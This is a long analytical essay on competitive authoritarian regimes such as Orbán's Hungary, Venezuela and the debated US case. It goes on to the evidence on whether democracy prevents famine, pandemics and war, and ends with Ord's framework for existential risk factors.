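Nearly two-thirds of the world's people live in countries that are neither liberal democracies nor outright dictatorships. Many of them hold elections that the government has made unfair but the opposition might still win. Writers on stable totalitarianism have said little about such regimes, although a rich democracy that backslides far enough is more likely to become one than to become totalitarian.

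### Real competition on an unfair field

*Elections Without Democracy* (Levitsky and Way, 2002) called these regimes competitive authoritarian. The opposition has real opportunities to challenge the rulers and even remove them. But the rulers break democratic rules so often that the regime "fails to meet conventional minimum standards for democracy", according to the definition quoted in the Journal of Democracy.

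According to *Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2010), democracies have free elections, broad civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field. In a competitive authoritarian regime, the government abuses state power so badly that at least one of these is missing, but the opposition still has a legal route to power. If there is no such route, the regime is fully authoritarian, even if it holds elections for show.

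Every government has some advantages over its rivals, so Levitsky and Way set a high bar for calling the field uneven. State institutions must be widely abused for partisan ends, the government must systematically gain from this, and the opposition must find it seriously harder to organise and compete. They look mainly at money, the media and the law:

- Mexico's ruling party admitted spending 13 times as much as the two main opposition parties combined in the 1994 election.
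- In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the state intelligence service paid private television stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of the opposition.
- In Belarus in 1996, the constitutional court stopped parliament from impeaching President Lukashenka, which helped him consolidate his rule.

None of this requires fraud on election day. Mexico's 1994 vote, for example, was technically clean. A ruler's defeat also doesn't prove that a regime was democratic. Rulers lost elections in Zambia in 1991, Ukraine in 1994 and Kenya in 2002, yet Levitsky and Way count all three regimes as competitive authoritarian.

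### How the type fits V-Dem's classes

V-Dem sorts countries into four classes. Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* lists the number of countries in each at the end of 2025, and Nord and colleagues give the shares of the world's population:

| Class | Elections and limits on power | Countries | Share of people | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for national leaders | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia |
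| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of democratic standards | 57 | 46% | India, Hungary, Russia |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair elections, but weaker limits on the executive | 56 | 19% | Brazil, Poland, United States |
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, and strong limits on the executive | 31 | 7% | Denmark, Japan |

V-Dem's category of electoral autocracy is the closest match to competitive authoritarianism, but it is broader. It includes Egypt and Kazakhstan, whose elections Levitsky and Way considered a façade in 2010. Some of the 57 electoral autocracies therefore offer the opposition no real chance of winning.

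The two schemes also differ at the democratic end. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt 2026) counts Poland under the Law and Justice party as competitive authoritarian, while V-Dem classed it as an electoral democracy in those years. The schemes now differ in the same way on the United States.

Countries have been moving toward autocracy. The number of liberal democracies has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31, and the number of closed autocracies has risen from 22 in 2019 to 35. Of the 44 countries now autocratizing, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have become autocracies.

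### How Orbán tilted the field and lost

Hungary under Viktor Orbán showed all three kinds of abuse. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office, describes the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 as offering a genuine choice but not a level playing field.

The government had removed the limits on campaign spending, and state-owned companies repeated the ruling party's messages in their advertising. Public broadcasters clearly favoured the government, and Levitsky and colleagues report that Orbán loyalists owned more than 500 news outlets. Members chosen by the governing parties dominated the national election commission and regularly voted as a bloc. The commission refused on technical grounds to consider half the complaints it received before the election. The authorities had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies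 in 2024 without an independent body.

ODIHR and its partners rated the voting itself positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited, and turnout reached 79.6%. Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost to Tisza, a new party led by former Fidesz member Péter Magyar. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's report on the transition, gives Tisza 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, against 36.7% and 52 seats for Fidesz.

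Tisza won 71% of the seats with 55% of the vote because of rules that Orbán had designed to benefit himself. *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen, 2026) explains that Orbán expected his opponents to remain divided, so he gave a large bonus in seats to the biggest party. Several smaller opposition parties then stood aside, and the bonus went to Magyar's party, Tisza.

Kelemen also gives the European Union much of the credit. For years, Orbán had used EU money to support a network of allies. At the end of 2022, the EU began suspending some payments over corruption and breaches of the rule of law. The economy stalled, and voters who had tolerated corruption while their living standards rose stopped tolerating it. The suspension probably mattered, but high inflation was also hurting Hungarians, and the two effects are hard to separate.

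In *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, Végh (2026) gives more weight to what Hungarians did. Magyar campaigned in rural areas where Fidesz had been strong. Volunteers watched for vote-buying in poor villages, and independent news outlets, increasingly funded by readers, published allegations by whistleblowers in the police and the army.

Orbán could have tried to stay in power anyway. According to Laczó (2026), many people feared that Orbán would declare a state of emergency, but he conceded unexpectedly early on election night. Végh thinks that heavy repression or large-scale fraud would have been very damaging, because the regime depended on looking democratic and the economy depended on foreign investment. She warns that this combination of a unifying challenger, a mobilised society, a weak economy and a constrained ruler will be hard to repeat.

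Magyar's victory also gave him a two-thirds majority, enough to amend the constitution. Orbán had used such a majority to dismantle the old checks on his power. Kelemen argues that Tisza may need the same power to undo Orbán's system, but that democracy will eventually need strong opposition parties too. *Breaking the Spell* reports that the new government moved quickly in its first hundred days to reshape the presidency, the courts and the media, sometimes controversially. The election showed that an electoral autocracy can lose power, but it is too early to know what will replace this one.

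### Venezuela, where the rulers stayed

In Venezuela, controlling the election authorities helped the government much more. In 2003 the authorities rejected the signatures that opponents had collected for a vote on removing Hugo Chávez. Levitsky and Way argue that the delay gave Chávez time to regain support, and he survived the vote when it took place. In July 2024 the authorities declared his successor, Nicolás Maduro, re-elected without publishing detailed results. Tally sheets that the opposition published from most polling stations showed its candidate winning easily, but Maduro stayed in office.

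Levitsky and Way's theory helps explain the contrast. They followed 35 regimes that were competitive authoritarian in the early 1990s. Those with close ties to the West democratized. Elsewhere, rulers with a strong party and state usually stayed in power, while weaker ones often fell but were rarely replaced by a democratic government. Hungary sold most of its exports within the European Union and received large payments from it, whereas Venezuela could rely on oil revenue.

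The theory also suggests that Hungary is not a typical case. Most of the hybrid regimes that Levitsky and Way discuss did not democratize, and at least 13 of the 35 had lasted 15 years or more by 2010. In some other countries, one authoritarian government replaced another.

### Whether the United States belongs in the category

The 2010 book mostly covered poor, middle-income and post-communist countries. A decade later, Levitsky and Way's *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* reported that such regimes were appearing in countries with strong democratic institutions. Their early 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Path to American Authoritarianism*, applied the idea to the United States. It noted that Freedom House had lowered the country's rating from 92 to 83 between 2014 and 2021, and predicted that democracy would probably break down during Donald Trump's second term.

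They used "breakdown" to mean that the United States would no longer meet the usual standards for free elections and civil liberties. They did not expect Trump to abolish elections or rewrite the constitution, and they thought Republicans could lose in 2028.

A year later, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt wrote that the prediction had come true. In their account, the administration had replaced professional officials at the Justice Department and the FBI with loyalists, and had then investigated or threatened dozens of Trump's opponents. Even investigations that lead nowhere can take up much of their targets' time and money and badly damage their reputations. As a result, other people had become more cautious. Large law firms represented the plaintiffs in about 75% of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term, but only 15% in 2025, according to Washington Post figures they cite.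 They admitted they had not foreseen how often the administration would override Congress, for example by cancelling spending that Congress had approved.

V-Dem's judgement is milder. It classed the United States as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025, the first time in over 50 years that the country had not been a liberal democracy. Because the US population is so large, this change helped reduce the share of people in Western Europe and North America living in liberal democracies from 82% to 42% in a year.

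American Affairs' *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?*, a June 2025 reply, rejects the label altogether. It describes independent courts, a press that reports aggressively on the president, and a well-funded opposition that governs many states. It argues that the upheaval in the civil service is a fight over who controls the state and has no bearing on whether the country is a democracy. It adds that authoritarian rulers very rarely destroy their own bureaucracies, because they want to use them. It accuses Levitsky and Way of stretching a concept they had built for places like Chávez's Venezuela.

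Many of the regimes in the 2010 book had uncertain elections, so American Affairs' argument that a country with a constrained president and uncertain elections must be a democracy does not work. American Affairs also found no sign that the government was systematically targeting the opposition, a claim that was easier to defend in June 2025 than after the investigations that Levitsky and colleagues describe.

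The complaint about stretching is more convincing. Under the 2010 book's standard, a regime is competitive authoritarian only if the government seriously handicaps the opposition. The Democrats' big victories in the November 2025 elections, which Levitsky and colleagues acknowledge, and their win in the 2026 midterms, which NPR reported, make that hard to show. A large opposition victory is not conclusive, because Magyar won one in Hungary too, but Orbán had far more control over the media and election officials there than Trump had in America. On the evidence so far, V-Dem's category seems to fit better, because American elections have remained competitive and fair enough while the limits on the president between elections have weakened.

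### Regime types in existential-risk writing

Early writing on existential risk dealt mostly with the two extremes. Bostrom and Caplan feared a tyrannical world government, and Dafoe warned in his 2018 research agenda of democracies sliding into totalitarianism. Caplan distinguished ordinary authoritarian regimes from totalitarian ones, but he was thinking of dictatorships in general and did not discuss governments that can lose an election.

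Hadshar's 2025 article on extreme power concentration comes closer, because the danger it describes can arise while elections continue. But she judges concentration by how few people make the important decisions, so a ruler who still faces a serious opposition would not qualify. Such a ruler might be on the way to extreme power, or might lose the next election.

### What the missing class changes

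Rich democracies rarely collapse outright, but competitive authoritarianism offers an easier route to permanent dictatorship. A leader wins a fair election, changes the rules by legal means, and then wins several less fair ones. Orbán governed this way for sixteen years. That is far shorter than the centuries that worry Caplan, but AI became far more capable between 2010 and 2026. A leader who only wanted to win another term could still be in office when much more powerful means of control became available.

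By then, the people best placed to object might have gone. V-Dem's measure of how well the US Congress can check the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a hundred years. Freedom of academic and cultural expression has declined in 41 countries over the past decade, including Hungary and the United States. A government that chooses officials for their loyalty is less likely to hear that a new surveillance system is dangerous or that an AI developer's safety claims are wrong. In Caplan's account of totalitarianism, fear kept bad news from rulers. That fear should be weaker in a competitive authoritarian regime, where people inside the state can still take what they know to independent journalists, as they can in Hungary.

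The strongest reason for calm is that these regimes often lose power. Indira Gandhi's government arrested more than 110,000 critics and activists in India in 1975 and 1976, then lost the 1977 election. Malaysia's ruling coalition fell in 2018 after more than half a century in power. Levitsky and colleagues think the most likely course for the United States is instability, with the country moving back and forth between a badly functioning democracy and competitive authoritarianism depending on which party governs. They do not expect entrenched authoritarian rule. Someone who knows only about democracy and totalitarianism could easily mistake the start of such a period for the start of a permanent dictatorship.

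But an average rate of recovery is a poor guide to the few countries that could do the most harm. Two of the 35 regimes that Levitsky and Way studied, Belarus and Russia, became much more authoritarian, and Russia has the world's largest stockpile of nuclear warheads. The kind of outside pressure that weakened Orbán would also do little against a great power. The European Union could suspend payments to Hungary, but no outside body has similar leverage over the United States or China.

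Nobody seems to have argued in print that competitive authoritarianism itself makes a global catastrophe more likely. Levitsky and Way study why some of these regimes democratize, while writers on existential risk have mostly asked how a dictatorship could last forever. Any direct link would have to come from the damage such governments do while in power to the press, the courts, independent expertise and other institutions. Its strength would depend on how much those institutions do to prevent disasters.

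## Whether democracies are better at preventing famine, epidemics and war

The best evidence that democratic institutions help prevent disasters concerns famine. Democracies have a very good record of preventing it, though not the perfect one people often claim. They also rarely or never fight wars against each other. The evidence on epidemics is weaker. Most of this research compares democracies with other countries, and only a few studies follow countries as they become less democratic.

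### Sen's claim about famine

The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the 1980s that democracy prevents famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) wrote that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He thinks famines are easy to prevent because the victims are mostly poor people who can no longer afford food, even where there is enough. A government can save them by paying them to work on public projects, as India did during a severe drought in 1973.

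In Sen's account, elections give a government a motive to prevent famine, since opposition parties will blame it if people starve. A free press alerts the government to hunger and makes the deaths hard to hide. India's last great famine under British rule killed about three million people in Bengal in 1943, and Sen holds that famines disappeared once independent India had elections and a free press. China's economy was in many ways doing better than India's, yet nearly 30 million Chinese died in the famine of 1958 to 1961. The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to rapidly industrialise the country and collectivise its farms. The government kept to its policies for three years while they killed millions, and no opposition party or newspaper could object.

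In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) quotes Mao as later conceding that without democracy, leaders do not know what is happening below them and have to rely on one-sided reports.

The Chinese famine is also a reason not to treat state capacity as a safeguard in itself, because a weaker state could not have collected so much grain. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that in the famine years, rural death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. The state based its grain quotas on expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and did not lower the quotas when harvests fell short.

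In an essay on OUPblog, Sen argues that democracies prevent famine partly because public discussion makes people who are in no danger care about those who are. Elections do not fully explain the effect, since by his account a famine typically threatens less than 10% of the population, too few people to decide most elections. If he is right, a government that keeps holding elections but silences the press could lose much of democracy's protection against famine.

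### Famines under elected governments

A 2016 New York Times article claimed there was no record of people dying of famine in a democracy. This claim goes further than Sen, who ruled out only substantial famines, and several cases contradict it.

The best-known Indian case is the drought of 1966–67 in Bihar, a poor state of about 50 million people. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) reports official figures that imply roughly 50,000 extra deaths in 1966 and 175,000 in 1967. These figures are unreliable, and Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna, who examined them, thought they could neither establish nor rule out a large number of famine deaths. But surveys of what people ate also suggest a famine. In one cited by Myhrvold-Hanssen, average intake in several parts of Bihar fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200 within a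 year.

An approaching election delayed the response to the drought in Bihar. The state government refused to declare a famine before the 1967 vote, and the national government at first would not accept that the crisis was severe. The state government lost, and its successor declared a famine that April. Most of the grain shipped to Bihar came from the United States as aid, so it is hard to say how many people Indian democracy would have saved without it.

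Malawi had competitive elections and a fairly free press when floods cut its maize harvest by about 30% in 2001. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, concludes that thousands of people died, though estimates vary. One puts excess deaths at 300 to 500. Another, extrapolated from household surveys, puts hunger-related deaths at between 46,000 and 85,000, some of which would have occurred in a normal year.

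Malawi's government warned foreign donors in August 2001 and asked for food, but could not afford to act alone. Donors had advised it to sell much of its grain reserve, then withheld money partly because people with political connections had profited corruptly from the sales. Ten years earlier, under the dictator Hastings Banda, a much worse harvest failure caused no famine because donors responded quickly. Malawi received 234,000 tons of cereal aid in 1992 and only 48,000 in 2002.

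Rubin takes this as evidence against Sen, since the voters could punish their government but not the donors. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* blames Malawian officials who hoarded grain until prices rose, and argues that the famine is a reason for more accountability. Both explanations seem partly right. An honest government would have had more grain and more goodwill abroad, but would still have depended on foreigners to feed its people.

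In Niger in 2005, the elected president, Mamadou Tandja, denied that there was a famine and told the BBC that his people looked well fed. *Millet Prices, Public Policy and Child Malnutrition* (2013) reports that the previous harvest had been above the average for the preceding five years. But cereal imports had fallen by two-thirds and the price of millet had doubled, leaving more than 2.5 million poor people in a severe food crisis. Researchers still disagree about whether the crisis was a famine.

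The most serious counterexample is probably southern Sudan in 1988, where a famine killed more than 100,000 people during a civil war. Sudan had an elected parliament and a relatively free press, but southerners had too few seats in parliament, and the newspapers largely ignored them.

### Who gets help

Plümper and Neumayer explain such cases by arguing that a government can lose more support by helping the hungry than by letting them die. This can happen when the hungry are few and have little political influence, because relief costs everyone else money through higher taxes or food prices. A democracy still has to please more people than a dictatorship does, so it is more likely to help everyone affected. A dictator can protect a small elite and abandon the rest. In North Korea in the 1990s, for example, officials and soldiers took food aid meant for hungry civilians.

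Their data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000 support this. Famine deaths did occur in democracies but tended to be fewer. Mortality was also lower when famine affected a larger share of the population and when food aid was plentiful, and both effects were stronger in democracies.

Alex de Waal, who studies mass starvation, thinks that elections and newspapers are not enough to prevent famine. De Waal (1996), in *Social-Contract and Deterring Famine*, argued that Sen's claim held only in India, where a particular political history had made freedom from famine a right on which the government's legitimacy depended. De Waal (2000), in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine*, was more optimistic about other democracies, but thought success depended on political coalitions that would demand protection and enforce it. Rubin replies that Malawi's politicians cared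 a great deal about hunger in 2002 but lacked money and control.

De Waal has since compared famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression in *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025). He finds that very few famines occur in countries with above-average scores, and that the exceptions mostly involve collapsed states or persecuted minorities. In the countries he examines most closely, the famines that occurred at relatively high levels of freedom each killed fewer than 100,000 people, except in southern Sudan, although official figures put the toll in Bihar above 100,000.

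In a later essay for the World Peace Foundation, Raffael Hueberli counts 22 famines and severe food crises in Africa since independence. Thirteen were in closed autocracies, eight were in electoral autocracies, and one was in an electoral democracy (Nigeria in 2016, during the Boko Haram insurgency). None was in a liberal democracy. The count must either leave out Malawi in 2002 or treat Malawi as an autocracy, so it depends on a judgement that Rubin would dispute.

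The absence of famines in African liberal democracies is weaker evidence than it seems, because there have been few such democracies. Hueberli counts 22 famines in about 2,500 country-years of independence, or roughly one every 114 country-years. If liberal democracies accounted for 100 of those country-years and regime type made no difference, there would still be about a 41% chance that none of them had a famine. War also complicates the comparison, since 17 of the 22 famines occurred during conflicts, which can destroy both crops and democratic government.

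Sen acknowledges that democracies can fail to prevent chronic hunger. An essay published by India Together likewise contrasts India's success against famine with the endemic hunger of hundreds of millions of its people. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that every eight years or so it meant as many extra deaths as China's entire famine. A famine is sudden and newsworthy, while a child who dies after years of poor nutrition rarely makes the front page. The pressures that work against famine therefore do much less against dangers that build up slowly.

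### When the protection weakens

Hueberli argues that recent coups in countries such as Mali and Burkina Faso have weakened protection against famine there. That is plausible, but his count compares types of regime and does not test what happens after a country changes from one type to another.

Indira Gandhi suspended elections and censored the press for 21 months from June 1975, and India had no famine in that time. This is weak evidence that protection against famine outlasts democracy, since the period was short and the 1975 harvest was good. But officials who have run relief programmes for decades may keep running them, and de Waal's idea of an established right to food implies that people will go on demanding it. The danger would be greater later, after a government had replaced the officials and journalists who would have spoken up.

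Famine is not a realistic danger in rich democracies such as the United States. For existential risk, the question is whether elections and a free press would also help with a catastrophe that has never happened. A food crisis takes months to develop and officials know how to respond, but a government facing an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might have little time and no experience. The threat of losing the next election is also a weaker incentive if the catastrophe might prevent that election from taking place.

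Voters seem to give politicians little reward for preparing for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. If voters don't reward preparation for floods and storms, which they have seen many times, they are unlikely to insist on it for an unprecedented disaster.

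A free press and open government are more promising, because outsiders can find mistakes before a disaster. *Democratic Resilience* (Jehn, 2024) lists Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada among the countries whose national risk assessments cover some global catastrophic risks. New Zealand had kept its assessment secret, and experts criticised it harshly once it became public. Jehn knows of no similar documents from autocracies, though some may exist in secret. Publishing a risk assessment lets critics see what is missing, but the government may still fail to act on it, as happened in Britain before Covid.

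### Natural disasters and state capacity

Earthquakes and storms kill fewer people in rich countries than in poor ones, though they are no less common there. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that democracies and countries with better institutions also suffered fewer deaths. This may be because voters demand building codes and emergency services, or because the same countries have competent officials who enforce them.

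*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) tries to measure the second explanation more directly, using taxes. Countries with larger public sectors suffer less harm from extreme events, and so do countries that raise more of their revenue from income tax. Collecting income tax requires a state that can keep records and make people comply, which also helps it enforce a building code or evacuate a town. But the paper's review of earlier research finds that democracy and good government both reduce vulnerability, so state capacity does not simply replace democracy as the explanation.

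The effects of democracy and state capacity are hard to separate because the two tend to occur together. A democratic government may want to save people but lack the money, as in Malawi, while a capable dictatorship may use its power to make things worse, as in China. Backsliding could therefore increase the danger by weakening a leader's reasons to protect the public, even if the civil service stayed just as capable.

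### Covid deaths under different regimes

Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki found in *Political Regimes and Deaths in the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that more democratic countries reported more deaths per person in the first 100 days of the pandemic. Part of the difference may be because autocrats could impose lockdowns more easily. But democracies also tended to have older populations and more international travel, and to count deaths more honestly.

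Much depends on whether governments report deaths honestly. China reported nearly 60,000 Covid deaths in hospitals in the five weeks after it abandoned most of its restrictions in December 2022. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used internet searches and death notices from three universities to estimate about 1.87 million excess deaths among adults over 30 in the first two months. Their estimate ranges from 0.7 to 4.4 million, but even the low end is more than ten times the official count. China's restrictions had probably saved many lives before vaccines existed, so its overall record is less clear than either the early praise or the later death toll suggests.

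Poor record-keeping produces gaps too. The World Health Organization estimated that India had 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official number of Covid deaths. The Indian government rejected the estimate. Some deaths went uncounted because many Indians die at home without a doctor to certify the cause. In a 2022 paper on Covid, Neumayer and Plümper found that the gap between official and excess deaths tended to be larger in autocracies.

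Democracies' COVID-19 record looks better when measured by excess mortality than by official death counts. Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney (2022) found that countries with stronger democratic governance had lower excess mortality. Such comparisons rely on countries that register deaths reasonably well, and many of the poorest autocracies do not. Deaths also varied greatly among democracies. New Zealand and Taiwan kept deaths very low for two years, while the United States did badly, and studies of populist governments suggest that the leader in office may have mattered too.

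Francis Fukuyama argued in *The Atlantic* in March 2020 that the type of regime would matter less in the pandemic than the state's capacity and, above all, whether people trusted their government. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), a study of 177 countries up to September 2021, supports him on trust. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%.

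Trust may partly reflect other things, such as equality or honest officials, so a government might not achieve these gains by persuading people to be more trusting. The benefits of trust are also a poor argument for autocracy, because a government can win trust by censoring news of its failures, and people may then follow bad instructions more willingly. An opposition that exposes those failures may reduce trust while improving policy.

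Formal measures of preparedness did not predict Covid-19 infections or deaths well. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second. Experts assessed laboratories, plans and laws, but had no good way to predict how politicians and the public would behave in a pandemic unlike any in living memory. It would be as hard, and probably harder, to predict how today's democracies would handle an engineered virus.

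### Health after democracy declines

*Autocratisation and universal health coverage* (Wigley et al., 2020) studied democratic decline directly. It compared each of 17 countries that began to autocratize between 2000 and 2010 with a weighted average of countries that had not autocratized, much as Funke and colleagues did for countries under populists.

Health continued to improve in the autocratizing countries, but more slowly than the experience of comparison countries suggests it otherwise would have. Over ten years, life expectancy for five-year-olds, excluding deaths from HIV, rose from 64.7 to 66.1 years, compared with an expected 66.9. An index of how many people received effective health care rose from 42.5 to 47.6 out of 100, compared with an expected 51.1. Patients also had to pay more of the cost of care themselves.

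This is better evidence about backsliding than any comparison between established democracies and dictatorships, but something else, such as an economic crisis, could have damaged both democracy and health care. All 17 countries had low or middle incomes, and none was in North America or Western Europe. The losses were also gradual. Falling eight-tenths of a year behind in life expectancy is a serious harm, but it is very different from failing to stop a pandemic that threatens civilisation. The most plausible connection is indirect, since a country with worse ordinary health care will find a new disease harder to detect and treat.

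### What the democratic peace covers

The democratic peace is the finding that established democracies rarely or never go to war with each other. It does not mean that democracies are generally peaceful. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, and the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954 without formally going to war. Jehn cites a 2017 review in which Dan Reiter concluded that democracy causes peace between democracies, even after allowing for economic conditions and national interests.

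Scholars offer several explanations for peace between democracies. Democratic leaders may expect each other to settle disputes by compromise, as they do at home. They also have to persuade legislatures and voters to support a war, which leaves more time to negotiate. And they may lose votes if they back down from a public threat, which gives foreign governments more reason to believe the threats they make. This makes both sides less likely to start a war by misjudging each other.

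Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested whether voters are less willing to attack democracies in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would support a military strike on an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, along with its alliances and military strength. In Britain, support for a strike was about 34% if the country was not a democracy and 21% if it was. In the United States, it was about 53% and 42%. Describing the country as a democracy thus reduced support by roughly two-fifths in Britain and one-fifth in the United States.

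People were less willing to attack a democracy mainly because they felt less threatened by it and thought attacking it would be immoral. They did not expect the attack to be much more costly or likely to fail. The experiment shows how voters react when told plainly whether a country is a democracy, but not how they would react when its status is disputed, as with Hungary under Orbán or, in some scholars' view, the United States today.

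### Whether democracy causes the peace

Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economics explains the pattern better. Rich countries gain little from conquering land, since their wealth comes mostly from skills and investment. Open capital markets also let leaders show resolve without fighting, because a threat that frightens investors hurts their own economy. When Gartzke controlled for development, financial openness and shared foreign-policy interests, democracy no longer had a clear effect.

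Allan Dafoe disputed this in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011). He reanalysed Gartzke's data, corrected what he considered mistakes in the statistical model, and found that the democratic peace still held. Dafoe later wrote the research agenda for AI governance, in which he warned of totalitarian backsliding.

In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries to explain away the link between democracy and peace. By their measure, this link is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

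That result makes coincidence very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about which came first, because peace may also help democracy survive. Douglas Gibler argues in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that countries with settled borders can do without large armies and powerful central governments, which makes it easier for them to become democracies. If he is right, a country whose democracy declines but whose borders stay settled may remain at peace with its neighbours.

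### War and countries in transition

Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder warned in *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995) that countries becoming more democratic were more likely to go to war than stable democracies or stable autocracies. When a country holds elections before it has strong courts, strong parties and a responsible press, politicians may compete for votes by stirring up nationalism. Their argument is about democratization, but a backsliding democracy can also have real elections and institutions too weak to restrain the winners.

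The evidence is disputed. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson argued in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (2009) that the finding depended heavily on a few wars involving the collapsing Ottoman Empire before the First World War. Michael Ward and Kristian Gleditsch, in *Democratizing for Peace* (1998), found that becoming more democratic roughly halved a country's chance of being at war, but that rapid or uneven changes and reversals towards autocracy raised it. The result on reversals is one of the few that bear directly on democratic decline, although it includes many sudden collapses and provides little evidence about a slow takeover of the courts.

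In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks found that autocracies in which civilian officials could hold the leader to account were no more likely than democracies to start conflicts. Those dominated by one person or by the military were more aggressive. So a country that backslides into one-man rule should worry its neighbours more than one run by a civilian party that can remove its leader.

Losing one democracy slightly reduces the number of pairs worldwide that the democratic peace might protect. The 87 democracies that V-Dem counts form 3,741 pairs, and any country that stops being a democracy removes 86 of them. Most of those pairs would never fight anyway, because the countries are far apart or have nothing to fight over. A country with a high democracy score can also make threats. In January 2025, when V-Dem still rated the United States a liberal democracy, Donald Trump refused to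 rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark.

The democratic peace does not cover the conflicts most likely to involve large numbers of nuclear weapons, because neither Russia nor China is a democracy. Democratic decline in the United States would therefore not remove an existing protection against war with either country. It might still make war more likely if the president faced less resistance from Congress, officials or the press. But the president can already order a nuclear strike without the approval of Congress or a court, so weakening either would affect nuclear decisions less than most areas of policy.

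Public opinion may not be a reliable check on the use of nuclear weapons either. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which 20,000 American soldiers would die in an invasion. Nearly 60% approved of dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city instead, and approval hardly changed when expected civilian deaths rose from 100,000 to two million.

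## The argument that democratic decline is an existential risk factor

The usual claim is that democratic decline endangers humanity by making other catastrophes more likely. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives a way to state this claim precisely, and a researcher has applied the same approach to war between great powers. The argument about democracy is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on several unknown quantities.

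### How Ord measures a risk factor

Ord adapted the idea of an existential risk factor from public health. Researchers in that field estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, even though doctors record deaths from smoking under cancer or heart disease. Ord likewise measures an existential risk factor by how much existential risk would fall without it. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry that draws on his book, calls anything that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe an existential security factor.

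To measure a factor, Ord compares the total existential risk in the world as it is with the total risk if the factor were absent. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview, he imagines pressing a button that rules out war between great powers for a century. If X is an existential catastrophe and F is the factor, then:

contribution of F = P(X | F at its present level) − P(X | F at its lowest level)

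The vertical bar means "given". Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and guesses that the button would remove a tenth of it. Great-power war therefore contributes about 1.7 percentage points. The same subtraction can also be used to estimate the effect of a factor getting worse, which is often more useful to know about democracy.

On these guesses, great-power war adds more existential risk than many dangers that could wipe out humanity directly. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, so Ord infers that all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, come to less than one in 2,000 per century, which is less than a thirtieth of war's estimated contribution.

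A factor can matter this much because it acts on the largest risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, report that Ord gives a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe this century from AI whose goals conflict with ours. Anything that raises that risk by a tenth adds one percentage point. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000, so even something that made them ten times as dangerous would add less than a tenth of a point.

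Some people doubt that risks and risk factors differ. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a short forum exchange, points out that if democratic decline makes catastrophe more likely, then a catastrophe is also evidence that democracy had declined. The reply is that the difference lies in causes, and in what a person could change. This matters for democracy because an economic crisis might both weaken a country's courts and bring it closer to war, in which case saving the courts would not reduce the danger of war.

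### Clare's model of great-power war

In 2022, Stephen Clare, who later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism, modelled great-power war as a risk factor. He estimated a chance of about 35% that great powers would fight a serious direct conflict by 2100. He put the chance of war leading to an existential catastrophe by then at 1% to 2%, which is close to Ord's figure.

Clare described three ways rivalry between great powers could lead to catastrophe. Tension could hamper cooperation and speed up weapons development even without a war. A war could destroy civilisation directly. It could also leave the world more vulnerable to another disaster or to a victor who imposed permanent rule.

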